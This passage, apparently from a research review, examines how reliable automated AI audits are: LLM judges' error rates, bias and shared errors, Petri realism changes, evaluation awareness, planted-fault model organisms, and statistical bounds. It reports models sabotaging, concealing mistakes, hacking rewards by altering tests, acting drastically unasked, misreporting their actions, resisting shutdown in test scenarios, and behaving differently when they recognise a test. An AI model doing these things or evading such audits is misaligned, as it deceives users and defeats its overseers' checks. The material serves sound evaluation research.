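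Suppose people label another 200 transcripts and find 4 bad ones. The judge flags all 4, along with 14 of the 196 sound ones, so its measured false-positive rate is 7.1%. Putting these numbers into the formula with the 6.7% from the main set gives −0.5%, which is impossible. The constrained method gives about 1.6%. It accounts for the 4 bad transcripts that people found, and for the fact that a judge with a true false-positive rate of 5.6% could easily flag 14 of 196 sound transcripts by chance.

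Shen and colleagues also calculated the effect of fixing the sensitivity and false-positive rate in advance at wrong values. For small errors, the effect of a mistake in the false-positive rate is larger than that of an equal mistake in the sensitivity by a factor equal to the ratio of sound cases to bad ones. When 2% of cases are bad, that factor is 49. The table above shows the same pattern, which suggests that a team auditing for rare faults should put most of its labelling effort into sound transcripts.

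The method's gains are modest. On data about toxic comments and unsafe answers, it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that also sorts outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Because the error is squared, a typical estimate came about 5% or 16% closer to the truth, respectively. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. If the ranges exclude the judge's true error rates, the estimate will be biased, and more verdicts from the judge won't remove the bias. The method also handles only yes-or-no verdicts, and people still have to label outputs from the model under audit.

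### Simple questions and contested ones

AI judges can agree closely with people when the question is simple. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) asked 16 models for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data. Two judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, decided whether each response refused or complied, and three people independently labelled 1,000 of the responses. Agreement with the human consensus, measured by kappa, was 0.857 for GPT-5.5 and 0.868 for Opus 4.7, compared with 0.852 to 0.894 between pairs of people. Replacing a person with a judge therefore made almost no difference on this task. There was only weak evidence that either judge favoured its own provider's models.

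The task suited the judges because it had only two labels and the rubric counted any useful help as compliance. Refusals were also common, ranging from 28% of the most covertly worded requests to 79% of the most overt, so an imbalance between the labels didn't lower kappa. The two judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.942 across 20,548 responses, more closely than either agreed with people on the smaller sample. Although the samples differ, this suggests the judges may share some errors that people don't make.

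*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) asked six judges six less clear-cut yes-or-no questions about responses by GPT-4o mini. Of the English responses, 300 concerned automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 concerned violence, crime and similar subjects. The table gives the judges' raw agreement with one another, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement but allows more than two raters.

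| Question to the judges | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8%, alpha 0.40 | 95.5%, alpha 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | 73.8%, alpha −0.04 | 92.0%, alpha 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1%, alpha 0.19 | 90.2%, alpha 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2%, alpha 0.13 | 80.6%, alpha 0.52 |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77.1%, alpha 0.54 | 77.2%, alpha 0.52 |
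| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4%, alpha 0.19 | 53.8%, alpha 0.03 |

On helpfulness, raw agreement is nearly the same for both kinds of response, but alpha is 0.19 for advice and 0.78 for the other kind. This is partly because nearly all the advice got the same label, which lowers alpha even when judges seldom disagree. That can't explain the result for the safety of advice, where two judges gave different answers about a quarter of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, on the ground that a model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields at all, while the other judges labeled most of it safe. Because the judges applied different standards, a rubric that settled whether such advice is acceptable might remove much of this disagreement.

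Verdicts also changed with the language of the response. Vishnubhotla and colleagues machine-translated the responses into five languages and compared each judge's verdicts across the versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, marked the Hindi version of one response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but passed the English original, which also lacked them. GPT-4o mini was 100% consistent across languages, but only because it gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict, so its consistency is not evidence of accuracy. The study used no human labels, so it can show that judges disagree but not which of them is right. Its judges were also mostly small or older models, and stronger ones may do better.

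### Replacing the judge

If judges apply different standards, switching to a newer judge can change an audit's result even though the target hasn't changed. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this on four sets of answers that people had already judged, and no judge was best on all four. GLM-5.1 led on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons with 90.0% accuracy, MiniMax-M2.7 led on general comparisons with 85.7%, and mimo-v2-pro led on a sample of ordinary users' preferences with 74.2%. In *Reliability without Validity*, some judges' rankings shifted by up to 14 places out of 21 between benchmarks. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge with a high general ranking will suit a particular audit.

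Upgrades didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues tested 18 upgrades, each from one model to the next larger or newer one in its family. Only two showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for the number of tests, and both were upgrades from the smallest model. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on the tricky comparisons, and the smallest model changed 32%.

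Researchers disagree about whether judges still favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* reports that this bias has almost disappeared, with all 21 judges below 0.011 on its measure. But Yang and colleagues measured a bias of about 0.13 in the MiniMax judges when they padded answers with harmless filler. The two studies measured the bias differently, so a team concerned about length bias should run its own test with padded answers.

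Combining several verdicts corrects fewer errors than it would if the judges erred independently. Five independent judges that were each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority 94% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues took repeated votes from the same judge, the errors were highly correlated, at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on the tricky comparisons. At 0.95, a second vote adds almost no new information. Panels of different models also did worse than independent voting would predict.

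### Repeating the measurement

A judge can also give the same item different scores on different runs. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, researchers had GPT-4o mini score 200 items per task ten times. The resulting uncertainty was small enough, compared with the full spread of scores, for the judge to distinguish strong models from weak ones. But the uncertainty was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models, so the researchers recommend reading the ranking as broad tiers.

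If a judge scores each item only once, nobody can separate this noise from real differences. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) therefore uses three runs. It treats each score as a sum of effects from the system under test, the item, the judge and their combinations, plus noise. Adding more items averages out the effects of particular items but not a judge's general preference for one system over another. That preference limits how precise a comparison can become with the same judges.

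*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) borrows a threshold for acceptable variation from analytical chemistry and clinical epidemiology: the standard deviation of the assessments should be less than 10% of their mean. At least three quarters of the assessments then lie within 20% of the mean, whatever the shape of their distribution. For example, if a judge's repeated scores for a transcript averaged 6, their standard deviation would have to be below 0.6. A judge can pass this test and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* found that highly repeatable judges often had a strong bias towards answers in a particular position.

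These figures describe a judge's average behaviour, but someone reading an audit often has to decide whether to trust a single verdict. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) adapted a technique that manufacturers use to test measuring instruments. In a factory, several workers measure the same parts several times with the same gauge, and analysts work out how much of the variation comes from the parts and how much from the measuring. Ba and colleagues treated the items being judged as the parts and a panel of AI judges as the measuring system. Instead of simply repeating each measurement, they changed the conditions where they could, by swapping the order of the answers or using a stricter rubric.

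Each verdict's risk score combines three warning signs calculated from the results: how evenly the panel was split, how poorly each judge's confidence matched what the other judges' answers would predict, and how much the judges' preferences shifted when the conditions changed. Calculating the score requires no human labels.

Across five benchmarks, the panels' majority verdicts were wrong 26.9% of the time on average. Among the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores, 14.7% were wrong. The best simple measure of the panel's uncertainty achieved most of that improvement, lowering the error rate to 17.4%. The new risk score is more useful when the judges agree on a wrong answer. In one comparison, every judge chose the answer that people had rejected, so a simple count of votes would have shown no problem. But the judges' preferences were extremely sensitive to the order of the answers,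 so the item received a risk score of 0.967 out of 1. The score would still not detect an error that all the judges share and that persists under every change of conditions.

### When people disagree

All of these error rates treat the human label as the truth, although people make mistakes and disagree. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, studied whether models abandon a position under philosophical pressure, for example when a user argues that no self exists to hold values. A GPT-4o judge scored each response as holding the position, partly giving in or fully giving in. The judge's agreement with human labels on whether the model had given in at all was mediocre, with a kappa of 0.514 over 152 items.

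Two people who labelled the same 30 items agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the judge. Their kappa with each other was 0.395, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.405 to 0.469. The sample is very small, however. The two people gave the same answer on 21 of the 30 items, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 52% to 83%. In the larger set, the judge and the human label were at opposite ends of the scale for only 2.6% of items, and nearly all the other disagreements were between neighbouring labels. Both the people and the judge could tell a model that stood firm from one that collapsed, but they differed over how much hedging counts as giving in, which the rubric did not specify.

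How much room a judge has to improve therefore depends on the task. Yang and colleagues found that on general comparisons the best judge reached a kappa of 0.753, while people reached 0.920 among themselves. On graded answers to technical questions, the best judge reached 0.620 and people reached 0.562. A judge can score higher than people without being more accurate, because a single person's labels may contain more random error than the judge's.

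Human labelling errors are especially damaging when faults are rare. Suppose the people who label the 1,000 charity audits find all 20 bad transcripts but also mislabel 1% of the sound ones. Their answer key then lists 30 bad transcripts, ten of them wrongly. A perfect judge would flag only the 20 that are actually bad, so its measured sensitivity would be 67%. A second person who checked the 30 transcripts labelled bad would catch most of these errors.

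### What judges do well and badly

Current judges are good at questions when the answer is visible in the text and the rubric leaves little to interpret. They recognise refusals about as well as people do, mostly agree on whether a response about violence is safe, and rarely confuse clear misconduct with its opposite. They can also tell strong models from weak ones when the difference is large.

AI judges are much less dependable on matters of degree and on questions that need a standard the rubric doesn't supply, such as whether financial advice is safe or whether a response respects a culture. They also have trouble with omissions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it was better at recognising appropriate content than at detecting what was missing. This is a serious weakness in an audit of honesty, since the charity's bookkeeping assistant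 deceived the treasurer by leaving something out. Judges also have difficulty with unusual text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), safety judges did little better than chance on the outputs of adversarial attacks, although people had labelled only outputs that another judge had already flagged.

A developer could reasonably let an AI judge count refusals and have people check a sample. For concealment, sabotage or bad professional advice, the developer would do better to use the judge's scores to decide which transcripts people read first, and to add some randomly chosen low-scoring transcripts to find out what the judge misses.

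## Do good test results carry over to real audits?

A real audit can differ from the tests that measure a tool's error rates. A planted fault may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training. The situations an auditing agent invents may look artificial. The target may also recognise the test and behave differently from how it would with real users. A real saboteur might have learned to evade detection, unlike the overt saboteurs in the blind audit.

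### Planted faults and natural ones

Researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that training a model to show one behaviour can damage it in ways that distort the test. The eleven earlier projects they reviewed, including *AuditBench*, all reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully measured whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

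Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained, using one-word answers, to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. One of the models gave no reason when asked to explain its decision, whereas an ordinary assistant would have said something an auditor could use. On a scale where 100% matches the original model, the 80 models averaged 85.7% for chat quality and 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning.

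The damage also affected how well the tools worked, so a damaged test model can make a good tool look weak. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, the models regained much of what they had lost. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, improved most on the models that regained the most general ability. Among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the tool's success correlated at 0.76 with the model's general knowledge.

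Testing an audit tool on models finetuned for one narrow purpose can make a weak tool look good. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 altered models and reports that comparing an altered model's internal activity with the original's can reveal what the training was about. A commercial model has learned many things at once, so the same comparison may reveal much less about any one fault.

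Wang and colleagues' remedy is to blend the altered model with the original:

> blended weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights

At q = 1 the model keeps the full planted behaviour, and at q = 0 it is the original model. Values in between weaken the behaviour but make the model's abilities more normal. However, the method only makes a model more like its original, which may not make it more like a model with a natural fault. Testing tools on natural faults would be better, but those faults must first be found, so the test set would over-represent the ones that are easy to find.

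### How well models recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could sort transcripts into evaluations and real use. It reports the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a random evaluation a higher "test" score than a random real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families.

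The exact figures depend on the method. Every model judged conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, so the choice of comparison transcripts can change the ranking. Questions that work well on one model can also understate another model's ability by up to 0.08.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore also counted how often models mentioned unprompted that they might be in a test. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. These counts are a lower bound, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and evaluators often can't read all of its reasoning. Asking the model directly gives something closer to an upper bound.

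Souly and colleagues distinguish between clues in the environment that can give a test away, such as tool results that contradict each other, and clues in the task itself. In the charity audit, a ledger that doesn't add up would be a clue in the environment, and a convenient chance to hide a mistake from the board would be a clue in the task.

Better engineering can remove much of the first kind. The UK AISI team built a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and ran ordinary programming tasks in it. The best model could pick the simulated session from a pair only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But models still recognised that they were being tested when a scenario offered a chance to sabotage research, often because the stakes were high. An auditor can't remove those stakes without changing what the audit tests.

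Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Li and colleagues cite other experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test recognition changed the models' safety-related behaviour. Both results can be true, since a model may mention a possible test and then carry on as though the situation were real.

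The direction of the effect is also uncertain. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable.

### Petri's realism changes

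In Petri 2.0, Anthropic added a classifier that checks the auditor's actions before they reach the target and sends implausible ones back to be rewritten. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by adding specific names and places, removing language suggesting that nobody was supervising, and making opportunities for misconduct subtler and placing them later.

On Claude models, the two changes together reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. These are relative reductions, so a model that had mentioned testing in 40% of transcripts would still mention it in about 21%. Anthropic tuned the changes against what models said in their reasoning, and had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced awareness that models did not express.

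As a side effect of the changes, several targets took less initiative. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed the better-hidden opportunities. For example, a target can't conceal the double entry in the charity's ledger if it never notices it among 400 routine ones. The judge would then record good behaviour even though the audit hadn't tested the target's honesty.

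### What a realism win rate measures

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried a different remedy in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They gave Petri's auditor a library of real system messages, tool definitions and code to copy or adapt, because an auditor that has to invent a whole software project tends to produce one that looks too tidy.

To measure the effect of the change, a judge model was shown one audit transcript and one transcript of real use and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the audit. It would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. Across 50 audits, the rate rose from 4.6% before the change to 32.8% after it.

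The judge still identified the audit in two thirds of the pairs. This doesn't mean that the target recognised two thirds of the audits, because the judge could compare the two transcripts in each pair and knew that one was a test. The target sees only one conversation and has no such hint.

The result also depends on the real transcripts in the comparison. Kissane and colleagues used only 25 to 30 transcripts in each set, and one set came entirely from the first author's coding sessions, which involved lower stakes than most Petri audits. When they compared real conversations with each other, the judge tended to mistake the harmful ones for tests. Even a perfect simulation of a harmful request might therefore score below 50%.

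The method helped much less where the task itself looked suspicious. In a scenario where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero with the real materials. Rewriting the seed raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it only to 19.3%. Sample user messages also helped little in audits of ordinary chat.

### Does more realism change the result?

The 50 coding audits tested for reward hacking. Each target had to fix a bug, but one of the tests was impossible to pass, and the user had told it not to change the tests. Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not differ significantly between the more and less realistic audits.

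This is some evidence that audits in artificial settings had not been missing a large amount of cheating by this model. But a moderate change could easily have gone unnoticed. With 50 audits in each condition and a cheating rate near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 20 percentage points either way, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because the audits came from only five seeds.

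The judge could still recognise the more realistic audits as audits most of the time. If a model misbehaves only when it is almost certain nobody is testing it, neither condition would have revealed that. Kissane and colleagues raise this possibility and call the experiment preliminary. When they repeated it on the older Sonnet 3.7, cheating rose slightly in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

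A later study, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), did find changes. The auditor drafted four versions of each action. A copy of the target criticised each draft, the auditor revised it twice, and the copy chose the most realistic version. The table shows the results over about 149 seeds.

| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, revised actions | Concerning behaviour |
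|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The kind of misconduct changed too. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. In the realistic audits, it rarely did this and instead raised its concerns with the people it was working for. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work, and Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't.

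These changes don't show that the models had adjusted their behavior because they recognized the tests, since the revised audits were also longer, more gradual and less blunt, and so presented the targets with different temptations. The auditor also strayed further from its seeds, especially with GPT-5.5. To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers would have to keep the temptation the same and change only the signs of a test.

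Making an audit more realistic can also remove misconduct that the audit itself provoked. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite an audit of Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. The lower figure may well be more accurate.

Some developers avoid much of the simulation by replaying real conversations. OpenAI takes the opening of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue it. Evaluation awareness is then close to its level in ordinary traffic. But most outside auditors don't have real conversations to replay, and ordinary traffic may give the model few chances for serious sabotage.

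### What a clean audit establishes

Suppose an audit produces n transcripts and no flags. If the transcripts are independent, the chance of this is:

> chance of no flags = (1 − sensitivity × fault rate)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the fault rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For a large n, it is approximately:

> upper bound on the fault rate = 3 / (n × sensitivity)

With 2,100 transcripts, about as many as in the blind audit of the three saboteurs, the bound is 0.14% if the tool catches every fault (a sensitivity of 1) and 0.29% if it catches only half. Even with the lower bound, a service with a million conversations a day could have 1,400 bad ones daily.

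If people review the flags and dismiss them all, the sensitivity in the formula has to include the reviewers' mistakes. Souly and colleagues' judge flagged some transcripts for sabotage, and reviewers judged every flag they checked to be a false alarm. The remaining uncertainty is whether the judge missed any sabotage and whether the reviewers dismissed any real cases.

The bound is too low when transcripts share seeds. The 2,100 transcripts in the blind audit came from about 700 seeds, or roughly three transcripts per seed. If a target always responded to the same seed in the same way, the second and third transcripts would add no information, and the effective sample size n would be about 700. Real targets vary somewhat, so the effective n is between 700 and 2,100. Similarity between seeds reduces it further.

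A more serious problem is that the transcripts may not resemble real use. The formula bounds how often the target misbehaves in conversations like those in the audit. To draw conclusions about real use, an auditor also needs to know how that rate compares with the rate among real users. If the target misbehaves in audits only a tenth as often as with real users, the bound for real use is ten times higher.

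| Assumptions about 2,100 clean transcripts | Upper bound on the fault rate |
|---|---|
| Independent, sensitivity 1 | 0.14% |
| Independent, sensitivity 0.5 | 0.29% |
| Equivalent to 700 independent transcripts, sensitivity 0.5 | 0.86% |
| As above, and the target misbehaves a tenth as often in audits as in real use | 8.6% |

If the target never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it suspects every audit, then even a large number of clean transcripts can't show how rarely it misbehaves in real use. Nor can they show how rare a fault is if it appears only in situations the seeds don't cover. Souly and colleagues say they might not have caught a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping detection.

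A target may also misbehave more often in an audit than in real use, because auditors deliberately create temptations that real users seldom do. Nobody knows the ratio between the two rates for a new model, so it is hard to estimate the failure rate in public use from a clean audit.

### Access, data and compute

Extra transcripts can't make up for everything an auditor lacks. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of three resources in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*: access to a model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. They trained small neural networks to carry out three auditing tasks and varied each resource separately.

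The first task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups. This difference shows up in the classifier's outputs, so more queries and a larger auditing network helped most. Access to the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was large enough to use them.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the classifier's response to a different input. An auditor that saw only the final yes-or-no prediction did no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.50), no matter how many queries or how much computing power it had. It improved only when it could see the classifier's raw score and internal activity.

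The third task was to detect lies by four language models. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and access to that layer. Access to more layers improved the results little.

The lie detectors did much worse on unfamiliar lies. Goyal and colleagues trained them on models instructed to deceive, then tested them on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew something when a user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie it was close to chance. Training on more transcripts usually made performance on these other lies slightly worse, probably because the detectors learned details specific to the first kind. A developer who published only the 0.99 would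 badly mislead readers about how the detector would do in a real audit.

The exact trade-offs may not apply elsewhere, because the first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs and a different auditing method might do better with the same resources. But the results suggest that an auditor should decide what it needs to find out before accepting output-only access, since more queries can adequately substitute for greater access on some questions but are useless on others.

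### When an imperfect audit is still useful

An audit can find a fault even if it can't be used to estimate how common faults are. If a person reads a transcript and confirms that the target lied to the treasurer, the tool's false-positive rate no longer matters for that case. The finding is useful as long as the auditor didn't push the target into lying and something similar could happen in real use. A developer can also run a quick audit early in training to reject a plainly faulty model, even though passing it would be only weak evidence that a model is sound.

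Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a trade-off between finding faults and keeping audits realistic. They spent about as much computing on longer audits as on the realistic ones, using 235 turns spread over several branches instead of 30 in one. The worst branch revealed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits but looked less like real use. Because current models rarely appear to game evaluations, they recommend extra turns for finding as much misconduct as possible in them, but they favour realism for anyone worried that a model is behaving well only for the test.

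Imperfect audits can also help compare models. Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seeds could bring out a given behaviour, and Anthropic calls that number largely arbitrary. But if two models are tested with the same seeds, auditor and judge, many of the tool's faults affect both scores in the same way.

Comparing two models' audit results only works if the errors are similar for both, including the effect of recognising a test. Suppose two models each conceal mistakes in 10% of real conversations. One never recognises an audit, while the other recognises half of them and is always honest when it does. The audit would show concealment rates of 10% and 5%, so the second model would appear to conceal mistakes half as often. Comparisons between old and new models are especially prone to this error because newer models tend to be better at recognising tests. An evaluator can check for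 it by repeating the comparison at several levels of realism. If the gap between the models shrinks or reverses as the audits become more realistic, the original ranking is not a safe basis for choosing between them.

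## Who checks the automated checker?

Every test described so far depends on another checker, which can also be wrong. In *AuditBench*, for example, another model marks the agent's guesses, so the agent's success rate is only as reliable as that marking. In *AI auditing AI*, the policy scholar Alan Shark asks "who audits the auditor?" when one AI audits another, and calls this the infinite regress problem.

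One argument is that a user should believe a tool's verdict only if somebody has checked the tool. Whoever checks it can also make mistakes, so that check needs its own check, and so on without end. Taken strictly, this argument would rule out believing any audit, including one done entirely by people.

The argument wrongly assumes that a verdict is always as hard to check as it was to reach. If a judge claims that the target hid the duplicate £4,000 donation, a person can read the cited message and check the claim in a minute, without knowing the judge's error rate. In an auditing game, the researchers know the answer because they planted the fault. The chain of checks can stop in both cases. The regress is mainly a problem when a tool reports that it found nothing, because there is no message to read and somebody would have to repeat the search.

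### Agreement and shared errors

A common response is to add a second checker. This helps only if the second checker tends to miss different faults from the first. Suppose two tools each miss a share m of all faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they miss faults independently and 1 means that they miss exactly the same ones. Then:

> share of faults that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

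The table shows the result for 100 faults when each tool misses 10 of them.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both tools miss | Faults on which the tools agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 91 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 98.2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

If the two tools' misses are independent, the second tool cuts the number of undetected faults from 10 to 1. If their misses have a correlation of 0.9, it catches fewer than one extra fault. The tools also agree more often as the correlation rises, so they agree most when the second tool adds nothing. If a developer reports that two tools agreed on 98% of cases, the tools may both be accurate or they may share a weakness, and only testing them on cases with known answers can show which.

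### People as the final check

Shark argues that humans must still make the final judgement. People probably make different mistakes from models, so their misses should be less correlated with a judge's. But they can read only a sample. In the earlier example, the judge cleared 933 charity audits, 2 of which were bad. Someone who read 200 of these at random would have a 38% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 725. Spot checks are a good way to find errors that a judge makes often, but a poor way to find rare ones.

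People can also judge less independently when they start from the tool's conclusion. Shark warns that managers may rely on "AI-certified AI" without questioning how the AI reached its verdict. In the blind audit of three saboteurs, the human auditor would probably have missed two if he had checked only whether the automated report was coherent, instead of going back to the transcripts.

### Judges from other companies

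Using a judge from another company at least prevents a model from grading its own answers or those of a closely related model. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested how much this matters. The study took 50 conversations from HealthBench, a public medical benchmark, and deleted the second half of the user's last message in each. A safe model should notice the gap and hedge or ask a question rather than answer confidently. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered all 50, and the same four models then judged all 200 answers.

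A judge that gives its own company's model high marks may give every model high marks. Afrasyab therefore estimated each judge's general leniency and looked for extra credit to its own company's models beyond that. Some remained, about 10 percentage points for GPT-5.5. Leaving out each model's own-company judge changed which model appeared to give the fewest overconfident answers.

The evidence for this favouritism is thin. Afrasyab compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings and got a p-value of 0.04, or about 1 in 24, the lowest this test can produce. Afrasyab added the four-judge panel after seeing reviewers' comments. The earlier study of research misconduct found only weak signs of favouritism when judges decided whether a model had refused. The two results are compatible, since a clear refusal leaves a judge less room to be generous than a partly hedged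 medical answer.

Using judges from other companies doesn't ensure that their ratings match people's. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, also a physician, labelled 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician found appropriate caution in 52% and the other in 70%. The four judges found it in 66% to 84%, and all four were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician. Agreement among the judges, corrected for chance, was 0.65 across the full set of answers, but each judge's agreement with the majority view of the three human raters was only 0.20 to 0.43.

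A panel is more reliable than a single judge because averaging reduces the effect of individual quirks. It isn't necessarily more valid, because averaging doesn't remove leniency that the judges share. On average, the panel credited 76% of the 50 answers with appropriate caution, compared with 54% for the human majority. If the human majority is right, adding more judges with the same leniency would make the panel's estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the correct figure.

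It is uncertain how lenient the judges were, because the two independent clinicians were 18 points apart and the more generous one fell within the judges' range. The test material was also imperfect. The 50 answers responded to 33 shortened conversations, and Afrasyab found that 14 of those conversations could still be answered safely. But when Afrasyab kept only the clinical cases in which necessary information was missing, the gap between the panel and the human majority grew from 21 to 29 points. Poor test material therefore doesn't seem to explain the judges' leniency.

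### Conclusions and raw evidence

Two checkers can also share errors because one reads the other's conclusions. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, studied this in a simulated supply chain that takes a product from raw-material certification to a shop. An AI agent handles each of the six steps and files a report. In some runs, the simulation introduces a defect at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicts earlier ones. An auditor model from a different company then has to name the step where the defect entered.

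Each report records whether the agent raised an alarm, what kind of problem it saw, which step it suspected and what it had observed. The auditor read these reports in one condition and the raw documents from the same runs in another. Arslan also tested a version of the reports with only the clause "Suspected origin: step N" deleted. The table shows how often the auditor named the right step.

| Agents filing the reports | Had any agent named the true source? | Full reports | Reports without the clause | Raw documents |
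|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 4.1% | 45.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 70.5% | 55.7% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | 8.7% | 35.4% | 69.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | 80.6% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

When no GPT-4.1 mini agent had named the true source, the auditor found it from the full reports in only 4.1% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing among the five steps. The auditor did worse than chance because it nearly always chose one of the agents' suspects, all of which were wrong. When it read the raw documents, it found the source in 60.3% of the same cases.

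Deleting the clause raised the success rate in these cases by 41.2 percentage points. The observations in the reports hadn't changed, so the agents' stated conclusion must have caused much of the failure. But the deletion also had a cost. When an agent had named the right step, the auditor lost a useful clue and its success rate fell by 14.7 points. Deleting the clause therefore pays only if the agents are wrong often enough:

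> break-even share of wrong suggestions = cost / (gain + cost)

For the GPT-4.1 mini agents, the break-even share was 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7), or 26%. They failed to name the true source in 59.5% of the cases, so the deletion helped. For the Claude Haiku agents, the break-even share was 25% and they failed in about 27% of cases, so the deletion barely changed the auditor's overall success rate, which went from 63.2% to 63.5%.

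Arslan also gave the auditor runs without any defect and told it that there might be nothing to find. It correctly accused no one in the 7,996 runs where every agent stayed silent. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent company in 34.4% of the GPT-4.1 mini runs and 62.6% of the Claude Haiku runs. With the Haiku agents, it was more likely to report a defect after a false alarm (74.7%) than in runs with a real defect (40.4%). The auditor was mostly passing on the agents' alarms instead of checking them.

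Arslan's preregistered hypothesis was that agents would raise fewer alarms when told that they shared responsibility for doing so, and that this effect would grow with the number of companies in the chain. The data didn't support it. The deletion experiment was an exploratory follow-up, so its results are more likely to be flukes.

The result is unlikely to be a fluke, because Arslan ran two replications and fixed the plan for each before collecting its data. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as auditors, deleting a wrong suggestion raised the success rate by 8.5 to 39.0 points. In a second simulation, of companies that build and test software together, the gain was 47.7 points with one set of agents and 61.1 with the other, and deleting a correct suggestion did no measurable harm. The size of the trade-off therefore depends on the setting. Both settings were artificial, and only one person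 checked a sample of the supply-chain cases for errors, so the exact figures may not hold in a real company.

In audits of AI models, then, a second checker should read the transcript before it sees the first checker's score. A second checker that reads only the first one's summary is likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, even if the two come from different companies. Arslan suggests keeping observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that an organisation can hide the conclusions from the auditor and still show them to people who need them.

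### Tools that audit benchmarks

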